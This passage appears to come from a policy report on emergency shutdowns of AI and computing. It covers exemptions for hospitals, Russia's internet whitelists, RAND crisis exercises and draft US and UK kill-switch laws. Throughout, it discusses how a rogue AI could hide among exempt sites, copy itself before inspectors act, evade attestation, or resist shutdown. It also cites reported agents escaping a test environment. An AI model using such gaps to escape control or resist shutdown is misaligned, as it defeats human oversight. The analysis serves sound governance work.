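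The worst disruption in Britain's power outage of 9 August 2019 was on the railways. Exempting them from the power cuts would have made little difference, because certain trains shut themselves down when the grid's frequency dropped. Some needed an engineer to restart them, and train companies canceled 371 services. Safety systems at an oil refinery also reacted, and the refinery needed several weeks to resume full operation. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, likewise attributes the disruption of other services to the providers' own safety systems and backup problems in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

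National Grid afterwards called for a review of which facilities the automatic scheme could disconnect, according to Networks' *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards*. But the hospitals' experience suggests that a tested backup can replace an exemption, at least for a short time. A shutdown of computing could last for days, whereas the electricity company reconnected all its customers within 45 minutes. Paper charts are also a poor replacement for a patient database, while a generator produces the same electricity as the grid.

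### Russia's permitted sites

Russia has the closest precedent for exempting online services from a wide shutdown. Since May 2025 it has regularly cut mobile internet across the country (Kolomychenko, *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?*, 2025). The stated purpose is often to disrupt Ukrainian drones, some of which connect through ordinary phone networks. In September 2025 the government published a list of services that would keep working, including government websites, marketplaces and the Mir payment system (Reuters, *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts*, 2025).

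Popularity mattered more than need in choosing the first list. The digital minister said that officials had compiled it from a ranking of the most popular sites (Interfax, *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites*, 2025). It had grown to more than 500 services by April 2026. That month's additions included a pro-government presenter's channel and an online cinema (Meduza, *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’*, 2026). Soon afterwards President Putin ordered that health care platforms and electronic payments stay available, according to The Moscow Times (2026). A compute list would attract similar requests for exemption, since any company would benefit from staying on while its competitors shut down.

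An exemption on the Russian list can also spread easily to neighboring software, because websites often share an internet address, or a block of addresses, with other customers of the same hosting company. The head of one such company says in Хакер's *Минцифры просит операторов CDN и хостеров вынести IP-адреса «белых списков»* (2026) that a single approved customer can bring the company's entire block onto the list. The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, complained that banned content and VPNs (tools for getting around internet blocks) were running on the infrastructure of some listed sites, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила* (2026).

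The digital ministry has asked hosting companies to move approved sites into separate address blocks. Changing addresses can interrupt service, because payment systems and links to other companies may depend on the old ones. Providers also don't always know which of their blocks are on the list. Separation also doesn't stop an approved customer from changing what it runs. A source in Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) described sites that register as online shops, pass the check and later post something else.

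The Russian evidence comes mostly from officials who want to censor the internet as well as stop drones, and nobody has published a count of the unapproved services that got through. Many of their users were presumably trying to read blocked websites. But if ordinary customers can benefit from a neighbor's exemption by accident, an AI looking for such neighbors could probably find them.

Secrecy is a further problem. The ministry has announced additions in separate notices but has not kept a single current list on its website, and mobile operators add services of their own, so the permitted sites differ from one operator to another. With a public list, a hospital could discover that its login company was missing, but an AI could also learn which sites to enter. Officials could publish the rules and privately tell each organization whether it qualifies, although an AI with access to that organization's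 email would learn this too.

### Conditions on an exemption

Officials could reduce the risk by exempting specific functions instead of whole institutions. An exemption for a whole hospital would cover payroll, research and donation pages, while one for looking up records and storing scans might cover only a few programs. Texas does something similar for electricity, where ERCOT's (2021) application form asks gas companies to request protection for individual meters. For computing, the provider would have to move the protected programs onto dedicated machines before any emergency, with costs like those the Russian hosting companies face. A narrower exemption would leave an intruder less room at each site but wouldn't reduce the number of sites. The login service that the exempt function needs would also have to stay on. That service may hold the logins of thousands of other customers, so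 it could be the most useful hiding place.

Attestation could show whether the protected machines are running only approved software. Each machine's signed report would include a digital fingerprint of its software, and the provider would leave the machine on only if that fingerprint was on an approved list. This would expose many substituted programs, but not the misuse of an approved program through a stolen login or a flaw in the program. A general-purpose language model is especially hard to approve because the same model can summarize a patient's history or plan an attack, depending on what someone asks it to do. A tool that only flags bleeding on scans is a safer candidate.

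Approved software also needs security updates, and each update changes the fingerprint, so the provider must either approve the new version quickly or leave known flaws in place. If the hospital installed an update that nobody had added to the list, the provider would shut down a healthy machine, which would be another false trigger. In the invented example, if attestation cut the risk at each site from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one infected site among 200 would fall from 87 to 18 percent.

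Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. This standard suits treaties, because inspectors can investigate afterwards. It gives less protection during a shutdown, since an AI that broke into an exempt machine might copy itself elsewhere before anyone acted on the evidence.

Blocking outside connections limits that danger. The provider could allow an exempt records system to communicate only with the hospital's wards. The hospital would then lose laboratory results and prescriptions that travel over the internet, and staff might have to phone for them. Any connection left open for a medical reason could also carry a rogue AI's traffic. The provider should also stop exempt customers from starting new machines, so that a stolen login can't be used to add more exempt machines. The AWS outage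 of October 2025 showed that running machines can continue for hours under that restriction, but a hospital whose machine crashed couldn't replace it.

Exemptions could also expire after a day or so unless officials renewed them, which would give officials a regular chance to remove sites that no longer need protection. Without expiry dates, emergency arrangements can last far longer than announced. In July 2026, only 30.5 percent of mobile sessions in Russia's Central Federal District were free of restrictions, according to *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026). But as with a short chip license, a missed renewal would cut off a hospital. Expiry also does nothing to stop an AI that stays quiet through each renewal.

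Human inspectors can notice things that automatic checks miss, such as an unlisted cable or an administrator who doesn't exist. A 2021 Texas law lets regulators designate a gas site as critical, and therefore protected, only if it is ready to operate in severe weather. The Railroad Commission began inspecting sites in December 2022, according to KERA News (2025). Inspecting computers during an emergency would be slow. If each site took four hours, 20 teams would need 40 hours of work to inspect 200 sites. If they found 80 percent of infections and closed those sites, the chance that at least one infected site remained would still be about 33 percent. Inspectors could work faster if they already had a record of each site's normal state, although an AI that was there when the record was made might be part of it.

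Unlike these conditions, simple backups shorten the list of exempt workloads. A hospital could keep printed medicine lists and a read-only copy of its records on a disconnected computer, and a bank could approve payments with fixed rules that run on general processors. Neither needs an accelerator. The backups cost money and take staff time even in years without a shutdown, and they need testing, as Britain's booster pumps showed. They also run out or go out of date. But a hospital that could manage safely for two days would need no exemption at the start of a shutdown. If the shutdown lasted longer, inspectors would have had those two days to check the hospital's machines before anyone switched them back on.

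## Crisis exercises and draft shutdown laws

Planners can prepare exemptions and backups, but officials would have to decide whether to order a shutdown during a crisis, perhaps without knowing who or what was attacking. RAND has rehearsed that decision with people who have held such jobs. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have drafted shutdown powers, and the drafts can be read as plans for dealing with a mistaken order.

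### An attack without a known attacker

Smith and colleagues ran their exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council, which advises the US president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. Eleven of the 12 players in the third run were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government.

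In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

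The players' first-turn recommendations depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a further move, for example against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought the country could not mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. If officials wrongly blamed an AI and shut down their own networks, they would harm their own country and leave the real attacker free.

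Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward aggressive preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This makes false triggers a concern, because an attacker might provoke a shutdown just by making officials fear a second attack.

### What the players wanted to switch off

All four groups doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They asked how to stop only the riskiest ones, but didn't know which those were. They used the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors as a list of what to unplug, and wanted to take the most vulnerable systems offline before the attacker reached them.

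A hospital could be on one list of systems to keep running and on another of systems to disconnect first. Both lists could be right if officials cut the hospital's outside connections but left its records system running inside the building. A list of sectors is too coarse to specify this.

The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. One was to isolate data centers that might be compromised. The name is misleading, because this would harm a hospital whose records were in one of those data centers. The players recognized that their emergency measures would have large social and economic side effects, but they couldn't estimate these effects and asked for analysis that nobody had done.

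Their suggested responses to the AI in the second turn ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examined the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper of November 2025. He found that measures such as high-altitude nuclear explosions and shutting down the global internet would do severe collateral damage with no assurance of stopping the AI. Damage to electronics would also make a mistaken decision impossible to reverse.

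One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Officials would then have trouble sending a shutdown order, and data centers would have trouble checking whether it was real. Canceling a mistaken order would be just as hard.

### Limits of the exercise

Every run used the same basic script, in which a rogue AI was responsible. No group could find out in the second turn that it had recommended a shutdown because of a software fault or forged evidence, so the exercise can't show how often officials would make that mistake. A version with several possible endings could test this. Smith and colleagues plan further runs, including some in which players can quickly identify the attacker.

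The players also had nothing at stake, and the researchers adjusted the scenario between runs. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis than of what they would decide. Groups with very different experience all wanted to know who was attacking and how to shut down only part of the infrastructure. Officials in a real crisis would probably ask the same questions.

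### What would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act

The main US bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the government power over AI models but not over cloud regions. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

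The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of the following had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended conduct by the AI that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the AI of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
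- a loss of control, in which the AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the test for deaths and economic damage requires harm. An AI could meet that test without going rogue, for example if a coding agent made an ordinary error that took down a large cloud service. The loss-of-control test could cover quite minor misbehavior.

The trigger is strict in another respect, because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already happened. Officials could not have made that determination in the first turn of RAND's exercise, when they didn't know that an AI was involved, let alone which company to order. The requirement guards against some mistaken orders, but it could also delay a justified one. The bill sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement,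 which is a weaker check than requiring a second approval.

The bill would help little in the opening case. If the agent used a covered model, the official could have the developer stop it. But a provider that only rents out machines would not be covered, so the official could not order the provider to stop the forty machines on the list. The boundary is less clear for a company that both sells a covered model and runs its own data centers. An order "may include" the listed measures, which leaves room for others.

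The Hugging Face breach might not be covered either. Broadband Breakfast notes that it began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. But the exception for testing might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

### Graduated steps and critical infrastructure

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users or accounts, and shut the model down completely. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

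That last duty applies when the Secretary writes the rules, perhaps years before an emergency. For the order itself, the bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". It doesn't expressly require anyone to weigh the collateral damage, C in the earlier calculation, such as the effect on hospitals. A court might interpret "proportionate" broadly enough to include this damage, but repeating the infrastructure duty in the section on emergency orders would be safer. This would delay an order very little if officials had done the analysis beforehand.

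### How long a mistake would last

Suppose that at noon on a Monday the Secretary mistakenly orders a company to shut down a model that a hospital uses to summarize patient records. The bill provides the following steps:

1. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's files and operating data, tells users where it can how the order may affect them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
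2. By noon on Wednesday, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime.
3. The Secretary has five days from the petition to decide. If the company used its full 48 hours, the deadline is noon the following Monday. No answer counts as a refusal.
4. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

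The model could therefore be off for a week before the company received any answer, even a refusal. If the company petitioned at once, it would have an answer by Saturday. Keeping the order in force during a petition makes sense, because otherwise a company whose systems were under a rogue AI's control could keep the AI running by filing one. But the official who issued the order is also the one who reconsiders it. The court is the only outside check, and the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

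A company can petition within 48 hours to argue that the order was wrong from the start. But if it fixes a real problem in the third week, as Anthropic did after the June directive, it is too late to petition. The company could still go to court or hope that the Secretary withdraws the order, which has no expiry date.

The hospital might get a notice, but it has no right to petition, even though it may know far more than the company about the harm to patients. If the company decided that a dispute with the government wasn't worthwhile, nobody else could appeal under the bill.

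Fines could encourage companies to shut down more than an order requires. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the maximum fine is almost 15 times that amount. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine and consider whether the company had acted in good faith, which might reassure a company that read an unclear order narrowly.

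The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, after which it would have to start again. House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so he'll be better placed to promote a new version.

### A switch left to companies

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to build in a shutdown switch but let them decide when to use it, according to Anews. This avoids mistaken government shutdown orders, and developers usually know their own models better than officials do. But a developer loses revenue when it shuts down a model, and it may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

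Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach AI used throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Such a switch would give a fault or an intruder one more way to stop a tool that protects patients from dangerous drug combinations. Limiting the mandate to the most advanced models would only partly address Paul's concern, because a prescription tool that relied on one of those models would stop when that model was shut down, even without its own switch.

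Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks and possible safeguards. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. Paul's objection did not defeat the bill, but it blocked the attempt to pass it faster than usual. The ordinary route also looked slow. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's three AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

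### Britain's proposals for data centers

A British proposal comes much closer to mass disablement. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could give a minister the power to shut down whole data centers. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the text. The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system in a data center had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk.

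That is easier to satisfy than the American test, because a reasonable belief can be wrong. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. Shutting down the wrong data center could itself cause such disruption, but the amendment doesn't require the minister to compare the two dangers. According to a speech in the Lords reproduced by Westminster Brief, the same bill regulates large data centers as essential services, partly because they hold National Health Service patient records.

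Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and regularly practice receiving and following a shutdown order. These exercises would test whether a real site could stop safely, which RAND's exercises could not. They would also need the separation between drill and live system that was missing in Hawaii.

Before reopening, a data center would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one. This makes sense after a real emergency, but after a false alarm there would be nothing to fix, and a hospital that relies on the data center would have to wait for the report. A separate procedure for orders withdrawn as mistaken would avoid this delay.

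Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment and the government had not endorsed it. The Commons had not considered it by June 3. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a June 16 debate on proposed new clauses, after which the bill went to the House of Lords. There, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency shutdown powers for AI systems and data centers, which suggests that Sobel's version had not become part of the bill.

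The government has preferred other powers. One of its amendments, in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister order an essential organization to stop using a particular supplier's product for reasons of national security. The order would have to name the product and allow a reasonable time to comply. The minister would have to consult the organization and the supplier first and publish a notice afterwards, with exceptions for national security. This process would let a hospital explain what it would lose, but it is too slow to stop an AI that is copying itself.

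In October the government added a clause that would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, with penalties for refusing, according to Elle Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Debate on the clause was due on October 26. As reported, it would let officials investigate AI systems, which might help them avoid a mistaken shutdown, but it wouldn't let them order one.

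### Authentication, cancellation and compensation

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with Sobel's amendment on the points that matter most when an order is forged or mistaken.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who authenticates the order? | Nobody named | Nobody named, but operators must provide secure channels for the minister |
| Who can cancel it? | The Secretary or the appeals court | The High Court in some cases |
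| Who compensates those wrongly cut off? | Nobody | The High Court can order compensation in the same cases |
| Are essential services protected? | The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules | No exemption |

Neither text requires a signature, a second official's approval or a call back to a known number. The American design does have one protection against forgery. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that there would be no government button and that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers. An intruder in the department's systems would therefore have to deceive the company's staff to stop a model. The company must also confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out an order, which would expose a forged one, but only after the shutdown. Requiring the company to confirm the order with the Secretary before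 acting would delay a shutdown by minutes and prevent the harm from a forged order.

The British amendment's secure channels would help most if ordinary communications had failed, as the RAND players feared. The channels would not protect against an intruder who took over the minister's end of one.

The "some cases" in the table are narrow. Computer Weekly describes a right to advance notice and a court challenge before a shutdown, but the amendment attaches written notice, a role for the High Court and compensation to a separate set of enforcement powers. Those powers let the minister close premises or turn off systems if an operator has broken the rules or seems about to. The amendment therefore protects operators suspected of breaking the rules better than those that cooperate. An operator that promptly obeyed a mistaken direction would get none of these protections, though it might still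 seek ordinary judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful.

Even where the High Court could act, the amendment would let only the operator or provider apply. A hospital renting machines in the building would depend on the operator to raise the hospital's losses in court. The case for compensating such tenants is that they did nothing wrong and bear losses from a shutdown meant to protect everyone. Having to pay compensation would also give governments a reason to check the evidence. But an official who expected a bill for billions might hesitate in a real emergency. A fund set up in advance could pay the victims without charging the official's department.

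### Whether stricter checks would cost time

Supporters of the bills mostly argue that the government's powers should be settled before an emergency. Lieu said that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A clear power might also reduce collateral damage. The June directive relied on export law, which offered no graduated steps and no backup for users, and officials with a more suitable power would have less reason to use such a law. In Britain, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, the group campaigning for Sobel's amendment, argued that a country isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't shut it down. Lord Clement-Jones called his version a last resort and a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

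In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a bill immediately against cyber intrusions, and that misuse or unforeseen problems were far more likely. He also expected companies to do no more than meet the official standard, when they might otherwise compete to be safer. In two of RAND's runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many networked products.

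Reason also reports worries that the American bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

Thierer's doubt about speed is harder to dismiss. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary may not learn of one until then. By that time, an AI that could copy itself would probably have spread too far to shut down. A shorter reporting deadline might speed up a shutdown more than any change to the order itself.

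Many of the stricter checks would apply after the order was given, so they would not slow it. An order could expire after three days unless a different official renewed it. Hospitals could have their own right to ask for an exception, and a judge could be on call to hear them. Lord Clement-Jones has proposed something similar for penalties under the British bill's national security powers. A tribunal would decide for itself whether the penalty was right, instead of checking only that the minister had acted lawfully, and the penalty would be suspended until it ruled. Reviewing the facts is especially useful when an order is mistaken, because a mistaken order may still be lawful.
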